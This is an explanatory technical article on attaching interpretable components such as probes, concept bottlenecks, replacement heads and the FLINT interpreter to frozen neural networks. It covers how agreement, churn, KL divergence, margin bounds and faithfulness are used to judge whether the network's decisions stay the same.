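# Adding interpretable components to a frozen neural network: when its decisions stay the same

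## What it means to freeze a network and add an explaining part

Adding an interpretable component to a frozen neural network is a way to explain a trained model without retraining it. Engineers leave the network's parameters unchanged, attach a small new part, and train only that part. They then use it to describe the network's decisions in terms people can follow, such as "has a crest" for a bird classifier or "close to cyclist" for a self-driving car. Whether the decisions stay the same depends mostly on where the new part's output goes.

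### The original model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To set the weights, a training algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Freezing a network means that training no longer changes its weights, though the network still computes outputs.

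It helps to think of a network that makes decisions as two functions in a row. The encoder, e, takes an input x (a photograph, say) and turns it into a list of numbers, the embedding z. The head, h, takes the embedding and produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible decision. The whole model is then

f(x) = h(e(x)),

and its decision is whichever option has the highest logit. A standard formula called softmax can convert the logits into probabilities, but it keeps their order, so it never changes the decision. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, write an image classifier in the same way, with the word "backbone" for the encoder. In their setting the head is typically very simple: it averages the features over the image and then takes weighted sums. Most of the computation, and most of what people find opaque, happens in the encoder. The values at any layer along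 the way are the network's activations at that layer, and the embedding is just the activation at the point where the encoder stops and the head begins.

A toy network makes this concrete. Suppose that for some input the encoder produces the embedding z = (2, 1), and that the head has to choose between class A and class B. Its weights are (1, 0.5) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. The logits are

- A: 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5
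- B: 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.0

so the model chooses A, with a softmax probability of about 62%. The first feature contributes 2.0 of A's 2.5 points and the second contributes 0.5, while B gets one point from each. A leads by half a point, so any added part that narrows the gap by more than that will flip the decision. With two features a person can read all this straight off the head. Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of features, and the features do not come with names.

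### Why people freeze a network

One reason to leave a deployed network alone is that somebody has already tested it. The test results apply to one set of weights, and any adjustment produces a new function that they don't cover. Leaving the network unchanged is the traditional advantage of "post-hoc" explanation, which is added after training. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020) write in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* that post-hoc approaches guarantee that the trained system's performance is unaffected, whereas keeping accuracy is a challenge for models designed to be interpretable from the start.

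Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Janusz and colleagues note that classifiers that justify a decision by pointing to typical parts of training images often need further training of the encoder. Their own design leaves the encoder frozen and trains only what comes after it.

A hospital or a carmaker may also have obtained a finished network without the examples its developer trained it on. Even a team that has the examples may lack the right labels. A popular kind of interpretable model, the concept bottleneck model, first predicts human-readable concepts and then bases its decision on them, so somebody has to annotate the training data with those concepts in detail. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start from a trained network instead. When the training data has no concept annotations, they take the concepts from other datasets or from written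 descriptions.

Freezing a network keeps its existing weights fixed, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole system will behave as before. Descriptions of these methods can blur this difference. CW-Net, for example, is a module that researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional plugged into the middle of a driving planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, it generates explanations "without altering the original deep learning model." But the same article explains that the last piece of the planner now has to use the module's concepts to decide what the car does next. The module can therefore influence the driving, which is presumably why the researchers also designed it to mimic the original planner's decisions.

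### Four places for the output to go

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) divides interpretability methods by whether the interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. Components added to a frozen network can be divided further by where their output goes. The output may not feed back into the network at all, or it may go into a last layer that is algebraically equal to the old one, into the decision, or into later frozen layers.

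If the network doesn't use the component's output, the component is read-only. It receives the embedding, or activations from several layers, and computes a description. The original head works as before, so every decision stays exactly the same, however poor the component is. The interpreter of Parekh and colleagues works this way when they apply it to an already trained classifier. A small network reads some of the classifier's hidden layers, computes a short list of learned attributes, and makes its own prediction of the class from them.

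An exact rewrite changes the form of the head but not its function, so it produces the same logits for every possible embedding, apart from rounding error. It splits the weights into pieces that add up to the originals, which can be done in many ways. In the toy network, the weights (1, 0.5) for class A are equal to (0.5, 0.5) plus (0.5, 0). The first piece contributes 1.5 points and the second contributes 1.0, so the logit is still 2.5. The challenge is to find pieces that mean something to a person. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) describes a method that approximates the weights of a trained head with pieces that stand for parts of an object, such as a bird's head, wing or belly. The method then distributes the residual, the portion of the original weights that the pieces don't account for, among the pieces so that they add up to the original weights.

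A replacement head is a newly trained interpretable head that takes the place of the original one while the encoder stays the same, as in the concept models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. This guarantees that the interpretable parts produce the decision from the same embeddings that the old head received, but not that the new decision matches the old one. Whether it matches depends on how well the training went and on the training target. Janusz and colleagues train their replacement with a standard classification loss, which rewards the correct class rather than the class that the original network would have chosen. Where the original network is wrong, disagreeing with it can therefore lower the loss.

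Finally, a module can be inserted between frozen layers. The early layers compute an activation, the module turns it into something more interpretable, and the later layers take the module's output in place of the original activation. This gives the weakest guarantee of the four, which is only that each frozen layer still applies the same rule to its input. If the module's output differs from the original activation, the difference passes through the remaining layers, which may shrink or amplify it.

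The word "post-hoc" in a method's name describes when the component was added, not which of these arrangements the method uses. For example, a post-hoc concept bottleneck is on the path of the computation, and by the criterion of Gao and colleagues it is an intrinsically interpretable design.

### Agreement and faithfulness

The wrapped model is the frozen network plus the added component, as people use them together. The natural measure of its agreement with the original network is the share of inputs on which both make the same decision. Whether the explanation is true is a separate question.

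The usual reference for the second question is Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Because an explanation approximates the computation and loses information, a determined critic will nearly always find an input where the two differ. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which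 inputs.

Agreement does not imply faithfulness, and the toy network is enough to show it. Suppose somebody adds two "concepts" to it. The first is the sum of the two features and the second is their difference, so for z = (2, 1) the scores are 3 and 1. For no good reason, this person labels the first one "yellow belly" and the second one "striped wing". A new head then uses the weights (0.75, 0.25) for class A and (0.75, −0.25) for class B. The logits come out as

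- A: 3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 2.5
- B: 3 × 0.75 − 1 × 0.25 = 2.0

These match the original logits, as they will for every other embedding, because the new head undoes the mixing. The wrapped model therefore agrees with the original on 100% of inputs, but its explanation that a yellow belly was the main reason for choosing A is nonsense.

The same trick works on full-sized networks. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove that a head on top of random, meaningless concepts can recover the original predictions exactly if the original head is linear, the embeddings lie in a flat subspace, and there are at least as many concepts as that subspace has dimensions. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, sets of concepts with real names were about as accurate as random sets of the same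 size.

Unlike Jacovi and Goldberg, Schmalwasser and colleagues call a set of concept scores "faithful" if it recovers the concepts present in the input. Scores can label the input correctly in this sense and still give a wrong explanation of the decision. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, give the example of a bird classifier whose "has red plumage" concept activates on every picture of a cardinal, although the crest drives the prediction. The concept detector is right that the plumage is red, but the plumage is not why the model predicted "cardinal".

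The mechanism can be wrong as well as the labels. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms put a list in the same order, so the sorted list does not show which one produced it. Olah trained a replacement for a tiny network that computes absolute values. When one input appeared repeatedly in the training data, the replacement learned a special feature for it, although the original network treats that input like any other. Olah calls the note very preliminary, but the problem matters in practice because two mechanisms that match on familiar inputs may behave differently on new ones.

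Faithfulness without agreement is easier to produce. If the toy network gets a replacement head with weights (0.8, 0.4) for A and (0.5, 1.2) for B, the same embedding gives logits of 2.0 and 2.2, so the wrapped model chooses B. Its explanation lists each feature's contribution: 1.6 and 0.4 points for A, and 1.0 and 1.2 points for B. These four numbers are correct and cover the head's entire computation, so the explanation is faithful, even though the original network would not have chosen B.

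So it matters which model an explanation is supposed to be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Models that reason in the same way do make the same predictions, so an explanation that leads to a different prediction cannot describe how the original network reached its own. Olah's example undermines the converse, that models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. People rely on that converse when they offer a high agreement rate as evidence that an explanation is true.

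Parekh and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their read-only interpreter is completely faithful to the classifier, because the two share hidden layers but differ in their last part. They note that the interpreter could make the final decision itself, so that the explanation would describe the network that actually decides. But decisions would then no longer be guaranteed to stay the same, because they would change on any input where the interpreter and the original classifier disagree.

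## How to tell whether the decisions are unchanged

The claim that a wrapped model behaves like the original can mean several things. From strongest to weakest:

1. The two models compute the same function, so every logit is the same for every possible input.
2. They make the same decision on every possible input, though the logits may differ.
3. They make the same decision on a high share of inputs from some source, such as last month's camera footage.
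4. They have the same average accuracy.

Each claim implies the next, at least roughly, but none implies the one before it. For example, models that agree on 99% of cases can differ in accuracy by at most one percentage point.

An exact rewrite of the head computes the same function, while doubling every logit in the toy network preserves only the decisions. For z = (2, 1), the logits go from 2.5 and 2.0 to 5 and 4, and the probability of class A rises from 62% to 73%, but doubling never changes the order of the logits. Similarly, Lal and Mithal (2022) show in *NN2Rules* that an algorithm can convert a trained network into a list of rules that gives the same prediction as the network on any input.

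Guarantees like these come from how the second model was built. Checking whether two arbitrary networks make identical decisions is much harder. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove that the problem is coNP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so no known method is fast on every pair of networks. They also found that tracking the difference between two similar networks layer by layer sped up proofs that the outputs stay close, but not proofs that the decisions match. For most replacement heads and inserted modules, people therefore test a sample of inputs, which can show at most high agreement on similar inputs.

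### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

Suppose the original and the wrapped model are each right on 900 of 1,000 cases. If they give the same 100 wrong answers, they never disagree. If they are wrong on entirely different cases, they disagree on 200. They can't disagree on more, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) gives the general rule that the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two error rates.

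Much of the evidence on how far modified models diverge from the originals comes from compressed language models. Compression usually changes the weights, so these networks are not frozen, but they pose the same measurement problem, which is to check whether a modified model behaves as before. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six ways of storing a model's numbers less precisely, on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

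Gains and losses nearly cancel even though there are more ways to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's top two options. The gap tended to be larger when the model was right, so right answers were less likely to change. When they compressed Llama2-70B to 4 bits with one method, 5.0% of its right answers on a multiple-choice exam changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. With four options, a wrong answer that changes has roughly a one-in-three chance or better of becoming correct.

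Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *The Illusion of Equivalency*. On a test with two options per question, the model Vicuna-7B and a compressed copy both scored 52%, but they were both right on only 29.4% of the questions. Each was right on a further 22.6% that the other got wrong, so they disagreed on about 45% of the questions. Both scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the two models could disagree often.

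### Counting the changes

The most direct measure is the agreement rate. Researchers have long studied its complement, prediction churn, which is the share of inputs on which two models decide differently. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) treated churn as a problem with software updates. When a company replaces a classifier with a slightly better one, many decisions may change for no benefit, which can disorient users and disrupt other software that relies on the outputs. Counting churn requires no labels, so anyone who can run both models can compare them on as many raw inputs as they like. Churn also raises a question of fairness, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that disagreement between models has led to concern that high-stakes decisions may be arbitrary.

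A high agreement rate can look more impressive than it is. Two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of cases by chance, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out, simply because both are right that often. A replacement head that agrees with the original on 85% of cases may therefore have learned the task and very little about the original. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

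kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 95% of cases. Chance alone would give 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. Measures corrected for chance need large samples. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) found that one such measure, which researchers use to compare the mistakes of people and image classifiers, was too noisy to resolve differences between models. The raw count is still the right number for someone who only wants to know how many decisions will change.

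The agreement rate treats all changes alike. If labels are available, it is possible to separate the changes from right to wrong, which researchers call negative flips, from the changes from wrong to right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives an example from two versions of the language model Qwen. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old version correctly chose the blue whale and the new one chose the howler monkey. The net effect on a benchmark score is

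new score = old score + (gains − losses) / number of questions.

This is a simpler form of an equation in *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) that separates the number of changes from their direction. If 60 of 1,000 answers change, 30 gains and 30 losses leave the score unchanged, while 45 gains and 15 losses raise it by three percentage points.

Flips in this sense exclude cases where the two models give different wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues left these out deliberately, partly because users may not care much which wrong answer they get. Including them would have raised the paper's multiple-choice flip figures by another 20–40%. These cases matter more for a wrapped model, because replacing one wrong answer with another still changes the decision.

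Flips can also be overcounted. Rababah and colleagues found that a model and its compressed copy were both right on 68.2% of questions, and inferred a flip rate of 31.8% from the remainder. But the two models' accuracies, 80.8% and 71.0%, imply that exactly one was right on 15.4% of questions and both were wrong on the other 16.4%. When both were wrong, they may have given the same answer, so the share of changed answers could be anywhere from 15.4% to 31.8%.

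### Comparing the probabilities

A count of decisions can't distinguish an option that barely held on to first place from one that was never in danger. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares all the probabilities. If the original gives option i the probability pᵢ and the wrapped model gives it qᵢ, then

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the options. KL is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so it can detect a drift before any decision changes.

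However, KL doesn't show whether a decision has changed. The replacement head described earlier moves the toy network's probability for A from 62% to 45%, which flips the decision even though the KL is only 0.06. A head that moved the probability from 62% to 88% would have a KL of 0.22 and leave the decision unchanged.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models. When two copies of the same model were compared on the same text, the one with the higher average KL divergence had nearly always changed more decisions. Average KL was less reliable across different models and texts, where the copy with the lower KL had changed more decisions in 11% of pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. One reason is that a few words with very large shifts can dominate the average.

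This mistake occurred in only about 1% of cases with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between pᵢ and qᵢ. The flip rate was typically about 1.05 times the total variation. Felicio attributes this to compression shifting logits much as random noise would, and warns that the relationship needs checking for adapters, small trained modules added to a network. It also needs checking for interpretable components, since their errors may be systematic. When both models can be run, Felicio recommends counting the flips directly, which takes no more computation.

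KL is also a poor guide to whether the changes are improvements. Nikolić and colleagues compared compressed copies of two language models and found that KL tracked how many answers had changed, but among the copies closest to the original, it had no significant correlation with overall benchmark scores. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), the standard KL function in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, can also return negative values, which are mathematically impossible for KL. The function was least reliable for the models closest to the original, which are the ones that matter here.

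### The margin test

The measures so far describe what happened on a set of test inputs. The margin test can show that a particular decision will not flip if there is a limit on how far the logits can move.

Call that limit e, so that no logit rises or falls by more than e. In the worst case the leading option loses e and a rival gains e, which narrows the gap between them by 2e. If L₁ is the original's highest logit and Lⱼ is the logit of any rival, then

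new gap ≥ (L₁ − e) − (Lⱼ + e) = (L₁ − Lⱼ) − 2e.

If the top two logits are more than 2e apart, the right-hand side is positive for the runner-up. It is also positive for every other rival, because they start further behind, so the decision can't flip. In the toy network, the gap is 0.5, so the decision can't flip as long as e is below 0.25. The replacement head flipped the decision by lowering A's logit by 0.5 and raising B's by 0.2.

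Wu and Xu (2026) prove a slightly stronger version in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*. The gap only has to exceed the difference between the largest and the smallest change in any logit, counting decreases as negative. Adding 10 to every logit, for example, is a large change that affects no decision.

A decision with a smaller gap might or might not flip. Also, e has to be a true limit, and the largest change in a test sample isn't one, because another input could produce a larger change. A limit is easy to calculate for a replacement head that takes weighted sums. If the weights for an option change by a vector d, its logit changes by at most the length of d times the length of the embedding. For the toy replacement head, this gives limits of 0.5 for A, whose logit moved by exactly that much, and 0.45 for B, whose logit moved by only 0.2. A limit is harder to calculate for a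 module in the middle of a network, because the later layers can amplify its errors.

Even without a limit, a small gap is a useful warning that a decision may change. When Wu and Xu ran the same weights with different software and number formats, the only decisions that flipped in five of seven configurations were on the 39 prompts, out of 500, with the smallest gaps. But *No Universal Signal* examined six updates of language models and found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which right answers turned wrong.

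*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) describes the alternative of training a second copy of a model and checking where the two disagree. On all eight held-out datasets, these disagreements predicted which outputs would flip after retraining better than a single model's uncertainty did. A team could presumably do something similar by training an added component twice, which takes fairly little compute if the network stays frozen.

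### What a test without disagreements can rule out

Suppose a team runs the original and the wrapped model on 3,000 independent cases and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is p, each case has a probability of 1 − p of agreement, so the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

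If a test finds no disagreements between the original and modified networks, the 95% upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. If the true rate were above the bound, the test would have found at least one disagreement more than 95% of the time.

A limit of 0.1% allows about 1,000 changed decisions per million. To lower the limit to one per million, the team would need about three million cases without a single disagreement. That may be practical, since the cases don't need labels. Cormier and colleagues describe comparing two classifiers on a billion unlabeled examples. Checking whether the changes are improvements is harder. In another of their examples, an update affects 0.1% of cases, so a labeled test set of 10,000 contains only about 10 changed decisions. At least 9 of them would have to be improvements for the result to be statistically significant.

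The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but three thousand video frames from a handful of car journeys are not independent because neighboring frames are nearly identical.

It also applies only to inputs from the same source as the test cases. In the toy network, for example, when both features are positive, the original head chooses A whenever the first feature is larger than the second, while the replacement head chooses A only if the first is more than about 2.7 times the second. If the first feature in the test data is always either smaller than the second or at least three times as large, the two heads agree on all 3,000 cases. But if images from a new camera produce embeddings like (2, 1), the heads disagree on every one of them, and no calculation on the old sample could have predicted this.

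Indirect measures can fail in the same way. When Felicio moved to a new set of programming tasks, the relationship between KL divergence and flips varied about three times as much across compression methods as it had before.

A good average can also hide a small group for which most decisions change. If the group makes up one in 1,000 inputs, the wrapped model could change every decision in it and still have a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-case test. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Wu and Xu report a configuration that agreed with the original on more than 98% of prompts but changed over 20% of the choices where the top two options were nearly tied. They recommend setting separate limits for the groups that matter, such as medical questions. Each group then needs its own sample, so a 0.1% limit for ten groups takes 30,000 cases.

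### Training on labels or on the original's outputs

Developers can train a component to match either the true labels or the original network's outputs. These targets conflict wherever the original network is wrong. Zhou (2004) called this the fidelity–accuracy dilemma in *Rule Extraction*, where "fidelity" means the agreement rate, not the faithfulness of an explanation.

Zhou argues from a single new test case that the network gets wrong. Rules extracted from the network lose accuracy if they repeat the mistake and lose fidelity if they correct it. A component that corrects the network's mistakes has therefore changed its behavior, even if the change is an improvement. If the network is 90% accurate, a perfect copy is also 90% accurate, a component with 95% accuracy must disagree with the network on at least 5% of cases, and a perfectly accurate component must disagree on 10%.

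Zhou's solution was to ignore fidelity when the network is only a tool for getting an accurate, readable model, and to ignore accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. Bewley revived this argument for modern explainable AI in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020), agreeing that there is no coherent halfway point. If the goal is to understand the original, Bewley considers a copy that generalizes better "an actively bad result", because it can obscure the original's limitations. For example, a hospital that wants to know why its network misses a certain kind of tumor won't learn much from an interpretable head that detects it.

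There is a coherent halfway point for a different goal, which is to improve a model without disrupting its users. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, train a new model on a mixture of the two targets:

target = λ × true label + (1 − λ) × original's probabilities.

They show that training on a mix of the labels and the original network's outputs is approximately equivalent to minimizing errors subject to a limit on churn, with λ, the weight on the labels, setting the trade-off. But even a small λ can reward a changed decision. Suppose the toy network gives A a probability of 62% and the correct answer is B. Once λ exceeds about 0.2, the mixed target favors B. If a component is supposed to leave decisions unchanged, it is safer to set λ to zero and train only on the original network's outputs, which also allows training on unlabeled data.

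Jiang and colleagues limit a measure such as KL instead of the share of changed decisions because that share is hard to train on. A small adjustment to the weights usually flips no decisions, so the share stays the same and can't guide training. A component can therefore match the original's probabilities closely in training and still flip decisions that were nearly tied, so its developers need to count disagreements on new inputs afterwards.

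## Probes and other components that only read the network

A read-only component leaves every decision unchanged, so there are no disagreements to count. The harder question is how much such a component explains.

### Training a linear probe

The simplest read-only component is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activation at one layer. Alain and Bengio introduced the method by training linear classifiers on the activations of two image networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Other read-only components produce sentences instead of a score.

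Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a layer carries information about whether a photograph was taken at night. The steps are:

1. Run the frozen network on labeled photographs and save each activation h with its label y, which is 1 for night and 0 for day.
2. Rescale the coordinates of h so that they all have the same average and spread.
3. Compute a probability p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where w is a list of weights, b is a single number, and sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1.
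4. Measure the error with the cross-entropy loss, −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], usually with a penalty on large weights.
5. Adjust the probe a little. Leaving out the penalty, add η(y − p)h to w and η(y − p) to b, where η is a small step size. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times.
6. Score the probe on examples that it was not trained on.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this formula and loss to language models that write out their reasoning. Activations from the same chain of reasoning are very similar, so the researchers split the data by question. Otherwise, a probe could score well by recognizing a chain from its training set.

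Step 5 changes only w and b, and treats the activation h as a list of stored numbers. The same calculation could also produce a gradient for h, (p − y)w, which ordinary training would pass back through the earlier layers to change their weights, but probe training discards it. When the wrapped model runs, the head receives the same embedding as before, and the probe's score goes to a screen or a log file.

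*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that when a probe fails to find a piece of information, the network may still store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

### FLINT: an interpreter that imitates the classifier

FLINT, the interpreter of Parekh and colleagues, is a larger read-only component. In its post-hoc form, training changes the interpreter g but not the classifier f. A small network, about three layers deep, reads the hidden layers and gives each attribute a score of zero or more. The interpreter then applies softmax to weighted sums of these scores to get a probability for each class.

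A probe needs labels for the property it predicts, but FLINT has to find its attributes without any. Its loss encourages a few attributes to be active on each input, and different ones on different inputs. A second small network tries to reconstruct the input from the attributes, which pushes them to describe patterns in the image. The remaining term compares the interpreter with the classifier:

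−Σ g_c(x) ln f_c(x),

where the sum runs over the classes c and the inputs x. The target is the classifier's output, not the true label. As written, the term is smallest when the interpreter puts all its probability on the classifier's top choice. If the classifier gives A 62% and B 38%, an interpreter that is certain of A has a loss of 0.48, while one that copies the 62% and 38% has a loss of 0.66. The term therefore rewards making the same decision more than matching the probabilities.

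To explain a decision, FLINT computes each attribute's contribution by multiplying its score by its weight for the chosen class, then divides each contribution by the largest absolute contribution. If the attributes were the two features of the toy network, their contributions of 2.0 and 0.5 to class A would become relevance scores of 1 and 0.25.

Parekh and colleagues treat the interpreter's output as an explanation only when the interpreter and the classifier choose the same class. The agreement rate is therefore the share of decisions that get an explanation. At 95% agreement, one decision in 20 would have no explanation. They suggest that a disagreement may be a reason to doubt the classifier's prediction, which is sensible but leaves the prediction unexplained.

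FLINT also has a version that trains the classifier and interpreter together. In that version, the interpreter's loss changes the classifier's weights, so only the post-hoc version is read-only.

### Information that the decision ignores

Adding a third feature to the toy network can show the main weakness of probes. The feature is 1 for photographs taken at night and 0 for the rest. The head gives it no weight, so the weights are (1, 0.5, 0) for class A and (0.5, 1, 0) for class B. The embeddings (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) therefore both produce logits of 2.5 for class A and 2.0 for class B.

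A probe with w = (0, 0, 10) and b = −5 gives the first embedding a 99.3% probability of night and the second 0.7%. The probe is right about every photograph, although night has no effect on the choice between A and B. Anyone who sees "class A" next to "night: 99%" on a dashboard could easily conclude that night influenced the choice.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states as a general proposition that a readout can recover a property from a network's representation even when the classifier does not use that property, meaning that setting it to any value leaves the classifier's output unchanged.

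Information can even reach the logits without affecting the decision. In a counterexample from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the last hidden state is Z itself, and the logits for the two options are 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is always −2 or −1, so the model always picks the first option and is wrong half the time, even though a probe on the hidden state always gives the correct answer.

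Large networks also contain information they don't use. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) studied language models that accept speech and images but can't use information about a speaker's voice or an object's texture. Probes could decode such attributes from the models' activations, yet removing most of the variation that carried them slightly improved the models' predictions.

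### Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two further reasons why an accurate probe may reveal little about the network. A probe with enough capacity can exploit noise when the activations don't contain the property, and any probe can pick up something merely correlated with the property.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the problem of capacity with control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary. Eftekharizadeh (2026) explains in *What Would Falsify It?* that a probe's accuracy on the real task has to be compared with its accuracy on a control task of matched complexity, because a probe that does well on both may simply be good at learning.

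It is harder to rule out that a probe's score also depends on a correlated property. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be the same for the food. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compares a score of T with a score of T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the second score is 1 or 1.5 for reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 for the others. Both scores therefore separate the two groups perfectly, but the second also changes when only the praise for the food changes.

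Klein found this problem in real probes on two language models. In the training data, the service and food labels matched 90% of the time. For the Qwen2.5-7B probes that were statistically tied for best, rewriting only the food part of a review moved the "service" score by 54–83% of the distance between good and bad service. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the systematic effect, but it removed less of the effect for these reviews than for other kinds of text.

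Probing alone does not show whether the network uses the property that a probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe found and then runs the rest of the network without it. They found that a probe's performance need not correlate with the property's importance to the task. These experiments alter the network's decisions only in a test copy.

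In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe an activation as a combination of a few active features out of a large dictionary, in this case 16,384. One ranking ordered the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and another by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both. Finally, the researchers removed small sets of features and counted how many answers flipped:

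| What was removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and strength of activation | 17.6% |
| 16 features ranked highly for both the probe and the model | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The paper's title overstates this result. Removing the probe's direction flipped almost one answer in five, so the direction influences the model. But using the probe's weights to identify the important features failed. A feature can align closely with the probe and still have little influence because it is rarely active. Selecting features with activity taken into account worked almost three times as well. The experiment mainly covers one model, one layer and one task.

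*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that, across four concepts in the small model Llama-3.2-1B, removing features that only the probe relied on never changed the model's top prediction, while removing features that only the output relied on always changed it.

Pushing activations along a probe's direction has sometimes had no specific effect. *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (Sudheendra and Srivastava, September 2026) tested probes for logical validity. According to Eftekharizadeh, the probes could tell valid arguments from invalid ones almost perfectly, even where the models' own answers were close to chance. Pushing activations along the probe's direction had weak effects, no more specific than those of pushing along random directions.

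*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a similar failure with a probe that predicted whether a model would carry an error through its reasoning. The error rate stayed flat when the researchers pushed the model's activations either way along the probe's direction, however hard they pushed, and a random direction gave the same result. Pooling three kinds of example with very different fixed error rates had made the rate appear to rise from 5.3% to 30.3% in an early summary.

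On the other hand, *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that removing two dimensions from one layer of Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy on logical inference to about chance but left general knowledge, working memory and multiplication largely unaffected. In Gemma4-12b, removing one dimension was enough. This is compatible with Sudheendra and Srivastava's result, because many directions can carry the same information and a probe may not find the one that later layers use.

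The way a probe is trained affects which direction it finds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains that, in a finite sample, even an unused direction will correlate slightly with the target by chance. Probes trained without a penalty on large weights decoded the target well but failed tests in which the researchers intervened along their directions. When the researchers used these tests to choose a penalty, the probes mostly passed. Tiwari and colleagues also found that one kind of probe kept an accuracy between 98% and 100% on the training data as they changed the penalty. But its 30 most important features changed almost completely between the strongest penalty and none, with an overlap of only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

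Even a large intervention effect should be compared with a suitable control. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions in which an "expert" endorsed a wrong option, then looked for a direction that carried this cue while the model explained its answer. In one model, the direction recovered the cue very well, and intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than using a random direction of similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had endorsed.

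### The case for building explanations in during training

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that these problems come from how developers train networks. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions, but it does not require the network to have variables that match human concepts, or changes to those variables to have the expected effect on the output. Anyone who adds a probe later has to look for an interface that the network was not trained to provide. They make the same criticism of several other post-hoc methods, including sparse autoencoders.

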